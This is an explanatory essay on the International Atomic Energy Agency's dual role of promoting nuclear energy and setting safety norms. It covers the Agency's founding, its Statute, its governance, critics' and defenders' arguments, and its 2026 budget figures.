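# The IAEA's dual mandate: promoting nuclear energy and setting safety norms

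## How promotion and safety came to share one agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation with headquarters in Vienna and about 180 member states. It began work in 1957 to spread the peaceful use of nuclear technology. Its staff now help countries plan power reactors and set up radiotherapy clinics. They also inspect nuclear sites for signs that nuclear material is being diverted to weapons, and write standards for protecting people from radiation. The Agency reports to the United Nations but has its own founding treaty (the Statute), budget and governing bodies.

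The IAEA exists to promote nuclear technology, and it also writes the norms for how safe that technology should be. Critics of this dual mandate argue that promotion distorts the Agency's work on safety norms. Safety concerns accidents and exposure to radiation, while nuclear security concerns theft, sabotage and other malicious acts. Safeguards are the inspections and bookkeeping the Agency uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Some writers use "dual mandate" to mean promotion and safeguards, where the concern is weapons rather than accidents.

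The founders worried a great deal about bombs. They seem to have thought much less about whether a body that promotes nuclear energy should also write safety rules, probably because of what they expected the Agency to be.

### A bank for fissile material

On 8 December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower addressed the UN General Assembly, mostly about nuclear war. He said the United States had set off 42 test explosions since 1945, the Soviet Union also had the bomb, and other countries would eventually learn how to make it. In *Atoms for Peace Speech*, Eisenhower (1953) then asked the leading nuclear governments to give uranium and fissionable material (the kinds of uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) from their stockpiles to a new international agency. The agency would store and guard this material, but its "more important responsibility" would be to share it out for farming,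 medicine and, as a special purpose, electricity in the "power-starved areas of the world".

Eisenhower saw a great practical merit in being able to start the scheme without a complete system of worldwide inspection. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of nuclear energy, had already failed in the Cold War. Fischer, in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997), thinks Eisenhower wanted to spare the new agency the same fate. Fischer helped negotiate the Statute, worked for the IAEA until 1981 and wrote his book for the agency's fortieth anniversary, but he is blunt about what went wrong.

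Nothing in the speech concerns reactor accidents or exposure to radiation. The one passage on keeping the material safe is about "surprise seizure".

The fissile material bank was the first part of Eisenhower's plan to go wrong. According to Fischer, its deeper purpose was to draw down American and Soviet stocks until neither side could launch a knock-out blow. The United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and the United Kingdom 20. Meanwhile, the American arsenal grew from about 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960. In *Looking back*, written in the Agency's thirtieth year, Fischer counted four main tasks that Eisenhower had in mind and judged that by 1957 none was likely to be achieved soon.

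### Three years of drafting

The first outline of a statute reached the Soviet ambassador in Washington on 19 March 1954, a little over three months after the speech. It already contained provisions for health and safety standards as well as safeguards, according to *Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957), a legal commentary by two advisers to the American negotiators. The commentary does not explain why safety was included at this stage. Presumably, anyone planning to ship enriched uranium to countries with no nuclear industry would need to send handling rules with it. The final statute is consistent with that guess, since most of its binding safety powers depend on the supply of materials or other help.

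The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, replied in April 1954 that the peaceful use of atomic energy could itself increase the production of weapons, an objection the Agency has faced ever since. The United States went ahead without the Soviet Union. Eight states (Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Portugal, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States) worked out a draft, and in August 1955 the United States sent it to all 84 members of the UN and its specialised agencies. By then the Soviet Union had agreed to join the talks. Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India joined too, and the group of twelve settled most of the text between February and April 1956.

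A conference at UN headquarters unanimously approved the Statute in autumn 1956, and seventy states signed it on 26 October. It came into force on 29 July 1957, the day the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Canada deposited their ratifications (treaty record in United Nations, *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 1957).

Before the conference, according to Bechhoefer and Stein, the hardest question was who would sit on the Board of Governors, the small body of states that would run the Agency between annual meetings. At the conference, safeguards took up about half the debate. India objected that the draft gave the Agency almost unrestricted control over the plutonium that a country's own reactors would produce, and with it a perpetual hold on that country's economy. The Soviet delegate complained that inspectors would visit only the states that received help,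 chiefly poor ones, and not the suppliers. The compromise let states keep, under safeguards, as much of the plutonium as they could use for research or in reactors they already had or were building.

The Americans also had doubts. Fischer quotes the official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission, which describes promotion and control of atomic energy as "contradictory" aims, each tending to damage the other. "Control" here means stopping the spread of weapons, so the concern is different from the modern complaint about the dual mandate, though it sounds similar. John Hall, who ran the Commission's international division, considered whether the United States should give up the policy. He concluded that it should not, because other suppliers, less troubled by the risk of diversion, would take over the market.

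Safety caused a different quarrel, over which agencies should be responsible for it. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, argued that protecting workers could not be the job of a body that dealt solely with atomic energy. The World Health Organization (WHO) planned work ranging from training radiation-protection specialists to the health aspects of siting reactors and disposing of their waste. Neither wanted to give up much of its role. The UN Secretary-General, however, had suggested that the United Nations should recognise the IAEA as the agency responsible for carrying out the objectives in the IAEA's Statute. Bechhoefer and Stein expected that, if this principle held, some of the specialised agencies would have to cut back their nuclear programmes considerably.

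In Bechhoefer and Stein's account, the ILO's argument was the closest the negotiators came to asking whether a nuclear agency should handle safety at all. Bechhoefer and Stein write that the Agency "combines two functions", by which they mean promotion and the prevention of military use. They mention safety standards later, in a list of the Agency's activities, after training and research.

### What the Statute authorises and what it requires

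In the amended Statute that the IAEA publishes, Article II sets out the Agency's objectives in two sentences. The first requires the Agency to try to "accelerate and enlarge" what atomic energy contributes to peace, health and prosperity around the world. The second requires it to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance does not further any military purpose. Safety does not appear in either sentence. The first includes health as a benefit that atomic energy should bring to people, which is different from protecting them from radiation.

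Article III of the IAEA Statute lists seven things that the Agency "is authorized" to do. Promoting research and practical use of atomic energy comes first, safeguards fifth, and safety standards sixth. Paragraph B then sets out the Agency's duties, using the word "shall". The Agency must follow UN principles, control the fissionable material it receives, allocate resources fairly, and report to UN bodies, but the paragraph does not require it to write safety standards.

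| Task | Article II (objectives) | Article III.A (functions) | Examples of duties elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting nuclear technology | "shall seek to accelerate and enlarge" | authorised (III.A.1 to 4) | Agency shall allocate resources for the greatest general benefit (III.B.3) |
| Preventing military use | "shall ensure, so far as it is able" | authorised (III.A.5) | Agency shall control fissionable material it receives (III.B.2) |
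| Setting safety standards | absent | authorised (III.A.6) | Board shall consider a project's safety standards before approving it (XI.E.3); inspectors shall check the Agency's own operations (XII.B) |

Describing the Statute as charging the IAEA equally with promotion and safety is therefore slightly inaccurate. The Statute makes promotion an objective, while safety is a function the Agency is permitted to perform, with duties attached in particular situations. This difference shouldn't be given too much weight, because the Agency has carried out its safety function for almost seventy years. But it does help officials who want to defend the promotion of nuclear power, since they can quote the Agency's stated purpose, while colleagues who want to put safety first have to rely on a function listed later in the Statute.

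Article III.A.6 also gives a limited answer to the ILO and the WHO, though it names neither. The Agency is to set its standards "in consultation" with the competent UN organs and the specialised agencies concerned, and "where appropriate" in collaboration with them.

The safety standards are binding on the Agency's own operations and on any national project that uses materials, equipment, services or information the Agency has supplied or arranged. Otherwise, they apply only at the request of a state or of the parties to an agreement between states.

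On paper, the Agency has considerable powers over projects it assists. Under Article XII its staff may examine a reactor's design, require the state to observe health and safety measures, and send inspectors with access "at all times" to the relevant places, data and people. Inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to correct the breach and informs all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still does nothing, the Board can cut off assistance and call for the return of the materials. Bechhoefer and Stein thought these inspection powers unprecedented. They also noted that the Agency could impose stricter safety rules than the host country's own, but advised it to do so only against hazards that might affect more than one state, such as a reactor accident that contaminated a wide area.

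The founders had tied binding safety rules to the IAEA's role as a supplier, but the Agency never supplied much. Many members of the US Congress preferred to bypass it and supply nuclear material directly to chosen partners, under American safeguards. The Agency approved many projects after 1957, but Fischer found that few involved significant nuclear plants or quantities of material.

This left the Agency with an advisory role. In 1958 it issued its first publication, a guide to the safe handling of radioisotopes (the radioactive forms of elements that hospitals and laboratories use). More than 400 volumes followed over the next sixty years, according to the IAEA's *Sixty Years ago Today* (2018), which also describes the present standards as "not legally binding". National regulators draw on the standards when they write their own rules. Once a parliament or regulator adopts a standard,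 it binds operators like any other domestic law, but a state may adopt only part of a standard or none of it.

### Who runs the Agency, and what it cannot do

The Board of Governors, which now has 35 members, holds most of the power. It recommends the budget, approves projects and safeguards agreements, and appoints the Director General. Under Article VI, the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", plus the most advanced member from each region not represented among those ten. The General Conference elects the other 22. The original Board had 23 seats, filled in much the same way, with some extra places for uranium producers.

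A country thus earns a lasting seat through the strength of its nuclear programme, and no seat depends on a country's record in radiation protection. This does not prove bias, since the states with the most reactors also tend to have the most experienced regulators and much to lose from an accident. But governments with large nuclear industries always have seats.

All members meet once a year in the General Conference, where each has one vote. The Conference can approve the Board's budget or send it back with recommendations, but cannot change it. Fischer notes that up to 1997 it had never sent a budget back. The Director General heads the staff, known as the Secretariat, for a four-year term, under the Board's control. The Statute gives the post little independent authority, although Fischer believes the holder's personality has done much to determine how effective the Agency is.

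The Secretariat has six departments. The Department of Nuclear Energy helps states plan, build and run reactors, and the Department of Nuclear Safety and Security drafts standards and organises reviews. The Department of Safeguards sends out the inspectors. The Department of Technical Cooperation manages the transfer of knowledge, training and equipment, mostly to developing countries. The other two deal with nuclear sciences and with management. The Statute does not prescribe these departments and leaves the organisation of the staff to the Director General. Until the mid-1990s, a single Department of Nuclear Energy and Safety handled both reactor promotion and reactor safety. The present separation is administrative, and the heads of the energy and safety departments still answer to the same Director General, who answers to the Board.

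The IAEA cannot license a reactor, close one or fine an operator. National regulators are responsible for licensing and enforcement, and Article III.D of the Statute requires the Agency to act with "due observance of the sovereign rights of States". Its safeguards inspectors have rights of entry under agreements with states, but its safety experts visit a power plant only at a government's invitation, unless an assistance agreement provides otherwise. The Statute's sanctions are mild threats to a country with its own reactors and fuel. They are the loss of assistance, the return of supplied materials and, for persistent violations, suspension from the privileges of membership.

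### Safeguards in return for access

According to Bechhoefer and Stein, a new member of the IAEA took on only two general duties: to pay a share of the administrative budget and, rather loosely, to pass on useful information. Membership alone does not subject a state to inspection. Safeguards began when a state asked for help. In its agreement with the Agency, the state then had to consent to inspection and promise not to use the help for any military purpose.

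This covered individual plants and consignments of fuel, which was plainly too little after France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, made the exchange general. Under Article III, states without nuclear weapons accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. Article IV recognises the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and commits them to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The nuclear-weapon states also promised in Article VI to negotiate on disarmament.

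The NPT changed what promotion means at the IAEA without amending the Statute. Many developing countries regard technical cooperation as something they are owed for giving up nuclear weapons and accepting inspections. A proposal to take promotion away from the IAEA would therefore affect the non-proliferation bargain, even if it were meant only to improve reactor safety. Safety standards have no comparable place in that bargain, and neither Article III nor Article IV of the NPT deals with accidents.

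### How safety became a main task

For roughly its first two decades, the Agency's safety work consisted mostly of publications and expert advice. Fischer calls it paradoxical that governments with advanced industries kept the IAEA at a distance when nuclear energy was doing well, but gave it more to do when something went badly wrong. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 expanded the Agency's role somewhat, and the explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986 expanded it much more.

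Five months after Chernobyl, states adopted two conventions through the IAEA, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance after them. The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994. Its parties report on the safety of their own power plants and answer each other's questions at regular review meetings. The IAEA provides the secretariat for these meetings. In 1997 the Agency replaced its Safety Series, a mixture of codes, manuals and panel reports, with the present series of safety standards. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, member states endorsed an action plan that called for more expert reviews and a reassessment of the standards.

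Governments gave the Agency many tasks but few powers on each of these occasions. The 1994 convention, for example, creates obligations for states, but no international inspector can enforce them. Safety became a central part of the Agency's work during the years when promotion was least successful. Orders for new reactors in most Western countries had already fallen sharply by the early 1980s, and after Chernobyl they fell almost to zero.

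### Measuring dose and counting harm

Most disputes about how a nuclear accident affected people are ultimately about radiation dose. The sievert (Sv) is the unit of dose weighted for biological effect. One sievert is a large dose, so people usually use millisieverts (mSv), or thousandths of a sievert. Natural sources give the average person about 2.4 mSv a year. Collective dose is the average dose in a population multiplied by the number of people, expressed in person-sieverts. If 100,000 people receive 10 mSv each, the collective dose is 1,000 person-sieverts.

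The linear no-threshold model converts such a figure into an estimate of harm. It assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is free of risk. At a commonly used value of about 5 per cent extra risk of fatal cancer per sievert, 1,000 person-sieverts would mean about 50 deaths. The estimate would be the same for a million people who received 1 mSv each.

Nobody could detect those 50 deaths by counting. In a population of 100,000, cancer from all causes will kill about 20,000 people anyway, and ordinary variation in that number hides the extra cases. Regulators use the model because it is a cautious basis for setting dose limits. Using it to predict a death toll is more contentious, especially when most of the collective dose comes from very small exposures spread over very many people. Two scientists who agree on every measurement can publish totals that differ several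 times over because one included only the contaminated districts and the other included the whole continent.

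## Why the two tasks might conflict, and why they might help each other

Anyone who studies a nuclear accident must decide which people to count. Critics suspect that someone working for an organisation that exists to spread nuclear energy will make that decision in a way that favours a smaller total. Defenders of the IAEA reply that promotion brought it members, experts and access, and that a safety agency without those would be of little use.

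Both sides usually argue in general terms, which makes their arguments hard to test. Each argument combines several separate mechanisms, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

### How promotion could distort safety work

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. It rarely involves bribery. More often, officials get most of their information from the industry, share its training and outlook, and find that strictness brings them more trouble than leniency. An official duty to promote the industry presumably makes capture more likely, but capture can happen without one. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the Washington watchdog group POGO, accused the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission of giving way to the industry, although the commission has no promotional task. So if the IAEA is lenient with the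 industry in some area, the dual mandate isn't necessarily the cause.

Critics have suggested five ways the Agency's safety work could go wrong. Three would give it a motive to favour the industry: its staff may come from the industry, it depends on member states that own or sell reactors, and its reputation is tied to the technology's. It would have the means to do so if it could influence the other two, which questions scientists study and how the world hears about their findings.

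The evidence on staffing is thin. According to SourceWatch's *International Atomic Energy Agency*, an entry in a wiki critical of the Agency, Hans Blix, Director General from 1981 to 1997, later chaired an advisory council at the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. John Ritch, a former US ambassador to the IAEA, ran the association. But both men moved into the industry after their IAEA roles. To support the argument, the examples would have to show people moving the other way, or officials softening their judgements with a later job in mind. It is also unclear what a reform would change. People who can judge whether a reactor's cooling system would survive a power cut mostly learned to do so in the industry, in national laboratories or at regulators, and a body devoted purely to safety would have to hire from the same places.

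There is more evidence that member states limit the Agency's safety work. The nuclear policy analyst Mark Hibbs (2017), in *Why Does the IAEA Do What It Does?*, recounts that the Agency sought to make its safety standards legally binding as early as the 1960s, but the Board of Governors has never agreed. After Fukushima, the Secretariat proposed that states formally commit to hosting safety reviews, and "powerful states" defeated the proposal. Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, describes a similar constraint at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Russian forces seized in March 2022. It argued in The Moscow Times (2024) that the Agency relies on the consent of its members, including Russia, and so cannot freely criticise either side or run an investigation that would clearly show one of them to be at fault.

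These episodes fit poorly with the simplest version of the critics' case. In both of Hibbs's examples, the staff of an agency that promotes nuclear energy wanted stricter safety rules, and governments stopped them. Russia would have similar leverage over an agency that worked only on safety, provided Russia was a member and its army held the plant. The episodes are connected to promotion less directly, through the Board, where the countries with the largest nuclear programmes always have seats.

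Four days after the Fukushima accident began, DNA India's *Chernobyl clean-up expert slams greedy Japan, IAEA for Fukushima crisis* quoted Iouli Andreyev, a Russian specialist who helped to clean up Chernobyl, as saying that any organisation that depends on the nuclear industry "cannot perform properly" and will always try to hide the reality. The IAEA had no immediate comment. The Agency depends on governments rather than nuclear companies, though some of those governments own such companies.

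Concern for its reputation could distort the Agency's work even without outside pressure. If an organisation has spent decades telling governments that nuclear power is safe enough to build, its reputation will suffer when a reactor explodes. In The Moscow Times' *Chernobyl Cleanup Expert Slams Japan and IAEA* (2011), Andreyev said that after Chernobyl the nuclear industry put its whole force into hiding the event to protect its reputation.

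In *Roundtable Review 15-24*, a discussion of a recent history of the Agency (Rentetzi, Buns and colleagues, 2024), the historian Toshihiro Higuchi points out that civilian nuclear power was central to safeguards and to the bargain behind the NPT, so Chernobyl threatened those as well. An official could therefore play down an accident and sincerely believe that this helped to stop the spread of weapons. That motive seems more plausible than a wish to protect reactor companies, and it might be harder to correct.

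A current version of the complaint concerns Rafael Grossi, Director General since 2019. Beyond Nuclear International's *More nuclear reactors?* (2024) objects that Grossi warned eloquently about Zaporizhzhia and proposed five principles for nuclear safety and security, but never treated the danger as a reason to reconsider building more plants. Linda Pentz Gunter, who directs the campaign group Beyond Nuclear, concludes in CounterPunch's *The IAEA Cannot Both Police Proliferation and Promote Nuclear Power* that the Agency cannot be "both nuclear policeman and promoter". By policing she mostly means stopping the spread of weapons, so only part of her argument is about safety. She also quotes Grossi's reply that the problem in Ukraine is the war, not nuclear energy.

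An agency that controls research can mislead people without publishing a false figure. Suppose it commissions a study of the people still living near a damaged reactor five years after the accident. Competent researchers may find little harm, but they will have missed everyone who moved away and the cancers that take ten or twenty years to appear. Beyond Nuclear (2024) accuses the IAEA of designing its first large Chernobyl study badly and leaving out key data, and of using a 1959 agreement to suppress findings by the World Health Organization. These are a campaign group's allegations, and settling them requires examining the study and the agreement.

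The aim of promoting nuclear energy can influence a press release even more easily than a technical report. A long report can give a range of possible deaths, explain which groups it left out and list the illnesses nobody could assess. A press release may give only one number and a sentence of reassurance, and far more people will read it. Even scientists who were careful in the report may have no say over the release.

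### What the Agency asks of national regulators

Critics of the dual mandate can cite the IAEA's own norms. Article 8(2) of the *Convention on nuclear safety* requires each party to take appropriate steps towards "an effective separation" between its regulator's functions and those of any body "concerned with the promotion or utilisation of nuclear energy". The article does not specify how much separation is effective. But it refers to the promoter as another body, so a regulator and a promoter that are departments of the same ministry would fit it poorly.

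The Agency's safety standards set out the same principle. The IAEA's *Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety* (2010), since revised, requires governments to ensure that the regulator is independent in its safety decisions and functionally separate from organisations whose responsibilities or interests could unduly influence it. IAEA-led teams examine this when they review a country's regulator, and the IAEA's report on the United Kingdom (2024) has a section on the regulator's independence.

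The Agency has applied the principle to itself on a small scale. It employs a regulator who oversees the use of radiation in its own laboratories in Vienna, Seibersdorf and Monaco. In 2024, at Grossi's request, a team that included ten senior regulatory experts from member states reviewed this oversight. World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time* (2024) reports that the team recommended, among other things, that the Agency consider formalising the arrangements that keep the regulator independent. But the staff who draft the Agency's international safety standards still answer to a Director General whose job includes promoting nuclear power.

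The cover of the 2010 standard also carries the Agency's fundamental safety objective, which is to protect people and the environment "without unduly limiting the operation of facilities". I don't think this wording is enough to show that promotion has influenced the safety text, because any regulator has to weigh protection against use. Otherwise hospitals could not run X-ray departments. But somebody has to judge which limits are undue, and a duty to promote nuclear energy could affect that judgment.

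### Does it matter that the IAEA is not a regulator?

The usual reply is that Article 8(2) protects licensing and enforcement decisions, which the IAEA does not make. Yukiya Amano, the Director General during the Fukushima accident, took this position ten days after the tsunami. He said "we are not a 'nuclear safety watchdog'" (Bellona, 2013) and that responsibility lay with the member states.

Unlike a captured licensing authority, the IAEA cannot let a dangerous reactor keep running. It gives advice, but a national regulator oversees each plant and is free to set stricter rules.

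The reply is weaker for the standards themselves. An IAEA document on reviews of reactor designs describes how work involving the British regulator moved from indirect references to explicit use of the Agency's standards, and presents this as a way to help regulators in other countries adopt the same judgements. If a standard were too lenient, those regulators would adopt the leniency too. Hibbs also thinks the Agency's technical standards and the value of its expert missions give it real authority that no treaty spells out. If a government refuses a review, its own public may suspect that it has something to hide.

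The reply hardly helps with accounts of harm, because people read the IAEA's statements about an accident's victims directly, with no national regulator in between. Bellona adds that much of the public thinks the Agency is the world's nuclear regulator, whatever its Directors General may say, so its statements carry a regulator's authority even though it isn't one.

### How promotion could help safety

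*Inspectors for Peace* (2022), by the historian Elisabeth Roehrlich, makes the fullest case for the dual mandate. Rentetzi and colleagues discuss the book. Roehrlich argues that the Agency's apparent weakness contributed to its success, because promotion gave states a reason to join and gave rival governments something to work on together. By "dual mandate" she means promotion and safeguards. Higuchi remarks that she offers relatively little on promotion and safety, so her argument needs some adapting to apply to those two tasks.

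Promoting nuclear energy may also help the IAEA spread its safety norms. Hibbs calls technical cooperation the main reason the great majority of members belong to the IAEA. A state that joins for help with radiotherapy or reactor planning also comes into contact with the safety standards and the people who teach them. Hibbs recalls a four-day IAEA seminar in 2006 for about two dozen countries newly interested in nuclear power. Beforehand, the leader of an East African delegation told him that his country aimed to have its first plant in ten years. Afterwards, he said thirty years. This is only one conversation, but an agency concerned solely with promotion would not have wanted that result.

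However, the assistance that brought states into the Agency did not make them accept its scrutiny. Higuchi notes that after Chernobyl few member states were willing to submit their nuclear power programmes to the Agency's review.

Promotion may also give the staff knowledge and access, because people who help countries plan reactors learn how those reactors work and whom to call when something goes wrong. Maria Rentetzi, who introduces the roundtable, sees no paradox in combining the two tasks. She and Angela Creager have argued that the early IAEA set out to be the dominant supplier of radioactive materials, standards and guidelines to create a body of nuclear law that would support the industry's growth. On this view, safety standards were part of promotion from the start. This helps explain why an agency that promotes nuclear energy would write them, but it also gives critics a reason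 to ask whose needs they serve.

Zaporizhzhia is a recent example of access. Margaret Doane, a senior IAEA official, told Rentetzi that the Agency had never before kept inspectors at nuclear power plants for long periods, and that their presence made its information very reliable. But Bellona attributes the access to the Agency's standing as a UN body that can talk to both Moscow and Kyiv. If that is right, a UN agency concerned only with safety might have got in as well.

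Another argument is that developing states would not join or pay for a body that only restricted them. Hibbs describes a long-standing deal, which some participants thought cynical, in which members tied growth in safeguards funding to growth in technical cooperation funding. The deal is good evidence of what poorer members want in return for safeguards, but weaker evidence about safety, because a country with a reactor has its own reasons to want advice on running it safely.

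Nobody knows what would have happened if the IAEA had not promoted nuclear energy. Akira Kurosaki, another contributor to the roundtable, points out that Roehrlich does not establish whether the agency would have lost its importance if it had restricted access to nuclear technology. The Convention on Nuclear Safety offers a partial comparison, since 57 countries had signed it by April 1995 even though it gives them no claim to equipment or money. But it also gives no outsider the power to restrict them, so their signatures are not evidence that states would accept a strict safety agency.

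### When one accident harms the whole industry

Promoters have a selfish reason to care about safety, because an accident at one plant damages the business of all the others. David Lochbaum, a safety campaigner at the Union of Concerned Scientists, accepts this point in PBS's *David Lochbaum the NRC is not doing its job*, recalling the group's founder's saying that you cannot have only half of a boat sink.

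American utilities acted on this after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. James Ellis (2015) reports in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* that utilities had ordered 237 plants between 1965 and 1978, and that 97 cancellations cost them billions of dollars. The accident was not the only cause of the cancellations, since high costs and slower growth in electricity demand were already hurting the industry. Still, according to an account of INPO published by the NRC, the utilities supported it because they recognised that the actions of any one of them affected all the rest.

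Slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, describe INPO's intrusive inspections, ratings that affect insurance premiums, and pressure that can lead to a shutdown. *Hostages of Each Other*, a sociological study by Rees, credits this self-regulation with surprising success. This is good evidence that an industry's self-interest can make reactors safer. It is weaker support for the dual mandate, because the industry created a separate body for the job, and the same slides describe INPO as focusing exclusively on safety.

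Grossi has drawn the same link between safety and the industry's prospects. In NucNet's *IAEA leads drive for increased regulatory harmonisation* (2022), he calls the highest standards of safety and security "indispensable for the public, governments and investors". He was launching an effort to bring national licensing rules closer together so that new reactors could start sooner, an aim he described as "getting it right and getting there fast". The two goals will often be compatible, but when they conflict, the shared fear of an accident is supposed to make the promoter put getting it right first.

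This all applies before an accident, when a promoter and a person living next to the plant both want the reactor to work. After an accident, the industry's further losses depend largely on how much harm people believe the escaped radiation did. A promoter then benefits from a low count of victims, whether or not it is correct, while someone who needs treatment or compensation benefits from a complete count.

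The industry's own safety bodies show that organisations can work to prevent accidents without disclosing much to the public. INPO keeps its reports confidential. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, its international counterpart, sends each member's chief executive a confidential numerical rating after a plant review, as its head told EPRI Journal (2017). Confidentiality has decent reasons behind it, since engineers probably admit more mistakes to colleagues than to the press. But it means that some of the best evidence that self-interest improves safety comes from organisations that do not publish their findings.

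A far-sighted promoter might still choose candour, because people tend to find out when they have been misled. Higuchi's account of the aftermath of Chernobyl gives this some support. The Agency's attempts to reassure the world backfired, critics accused it of a pro-nuclear bias, and it had to lower the public profile of its promotional work. But the risk of such a backlash did not stop the Agency from offering those reassurances. A backlash may also come too late to affect the officials responsible, since many radiation-induced cancers take decades to appear and the officials may well have retired by then.

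### What each view predicts

The two arguments disagree most clearly about what the Agency will do when safety or honesty would cost the industry something.

| Area | If promotion distorts safety work | If promotion helps safety work | Evidence against distortion | Evidence against help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | The Agency softens standards or reviews that would delay a reactor or offend a powerful member | States that receive assistance adopt standards and fix faults sooner than similar states without it | The Agency tells a client state to slow down, or presses for rules that its members resist | Assisted states ignore serious warnings and the Agency keeps helping them build |
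| Harm assessment | Studies leave out groups or illnesses that would raise the total, and errors mostly run towards less harm | Better access produces fuller data, and errors run in both directions | Independent bodies examine the same questions and reach similar results | Outsiders find major harm that the Agency had the access to find but did not look for |
| Public communication | Summaries and press releases are more reassuring than the reports behind them | The Agency publishes bad news early to protect long-term trust | Announcements keep the upper estimates and the main uncertainties | Bad news reaches the public through others while the Agency holds it back |

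The answers may differ across the three rows. An agency that fears the next accident and also wants the public to forget the last one would be strict about preventing accidents but reluctant to acknowledge the harm they cause. The shared-accident argument gives good grounds to expect this combination.

A low estimate of harm or a calm press release does not prove bias. Exaggerated fear of radiation also does damage, so officials ought to say when the risk is small. Their statements should be judged by whether the evidence available at the time supported them and whether the Agency gave contrary findings equal prominence. Critics' estimates of harm need the same checks, including those from Beyond Nuclear, which campaigns against nuclear power.

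Even if a distortion were proven, the IAEA's promotional duty might not be the cause, because pressure from member states could also produce it. The most useful comparison is therefore with a body that answers to many of the same governments but has no duty to promote nuclear energy. The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), which reviews the evidence on radiation for the General Assembly, comes close. If both bodies make the same omission, the dual mandate is probably not the main reason, but if only the IAEA makes it, the critics have a much stronger case.

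## Who pays for promotion, safety and safeguards

The IAEA's budget separates the work that every member must pay for from the work that relies on donations, so it should give some clues about whether dependence on governments distorts the agency's safety work. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) lists €758.9 million of activities for 2026. About a quarter of that had no funding when the budget came out, and the agency would have to find donors for it.

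### Three streams of money

The regular budget is the IAEA's largest funding stream, at €442.1 million in 2026. Nearly all of it comes from assessed contributions, compulsory annual dues that depend mainly on a country's national income. The United States pays the most. The Congressional Research Service's *IAEA Budget and U.S. Contributions* (2020) estimated US dues and voluntary payments at about $200 million a year in total. Budget decisions need a two-thirds majority of members present and voting in both the Board of Governors and the General Conference. If all 35 Board members vote, twelve can block a budget.

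Payments to the Technical Cooperation Fund are voluntary, but the Board gives each member a target based on its share of the regular budget, according to the Congressional Research Service. The targets for 2027 add up to €98 million, and members don't always meet them. By the end of October 2025 they had paid €70.6 million, or 72.1 per cent of that year's target, according to AllMind's machine-made summary of an IAEA report. If those figures are right, the 2025 target was also about €98 million, so inflation has been reducing its real value.

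Governments can also give money on top of the other two streams, as extrabudgetary contributions, and can usually earmark it for a particular purpose. The Agency labels planned activities "unfunded" in its budget tables if it cannot pay for them from dues. For 2026 these come to €159.4 million in running costs and €28.2 million in capital spending. The Agency hopes to raise these amounts, but donors may give more or less.

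Voluntary contributions made up 34.7 per cent of the Agency's €708.2 million revenue in 2025, according to the Group of 77 (2026), the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. That share presumably includes payments to the Technical Cooperation Fund as well as earmarked gifts.

### Where the money goes

The figures below are for 2026 and exclude capital spending. The Agency's preliminary estimates for 2027 have the same regular-budget amounts, and the draft update members discussed in May 2026 kept the freeze.

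| Area of work | Regular budget (€ million) | Share of regular budget | Technical cooperation projects (€ million) | Unfunded (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, fuel cycle and science | 47.7 | 11% | 19.3 | 22.9 |
| Nuclear applications (medicine, farming, water, environment) | 48.5 | 11% | 75.0 | 23.8 |
| Safety and security | 42.8 | 10% | 34.1 | 61.3 |
| Safeguards | 171.4 | 39% | none | 40.2 |
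| Managing technical cooperation | 31.1 | 7% | none | 3.0 |
| Policy and administration | 94.6 | 22% | 0.7 | 8.3 |
| Total (rounded) | 436.1 | 100% | 129.1 | 159.4 |

The 7 per cent for technical cooperation covers only the management of the programme. The projects cost another €129.1 million, which is outside the regular budget and comes from the Fund, earmarked gifts and small payments by the countries that receive help.

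Both sides of the argument over whether the Agency favours promotion can cite accurate budget figures, because the comparison depends on whether technical cooperation projects are counted. If promotion means nuclear power, nuclear applications and the management of technical cooperation, it gets €127 million from the regular budget, compared with €171 million for safeguards. Adding the technical cooperation projects in nuclear power and applications raises the total for promotion to about €222 million.

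Most of this promotion has little to do with reactors. Human health projects, chiefly cancer care, receive €35.2 million of the technical cooperation money, while nuclear power receives €6.9 million. A further €34.1 million goes to safety, including radiation protection and waste but not nuclear security. The regular budget provides about €35 million for safety, also excluding nuclear security. Technical cooperation therefore nearly doubles the money for safety, although diplomats in Vienna usually count it as promotion. This lends some support to the view that the two tasks help each other.

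### What each group of states wants

Developing countries still support the old deal, in which promotion grows in step with safeguards. In May 2026 the Group of 77 asked for a budget that reflects the "equal importance" of promotion, safety and safeguards. It also wants the target for the Technical Cooperation Fund to rise whenever the regular budget does, and to account for the growing number of countries that use the fund.

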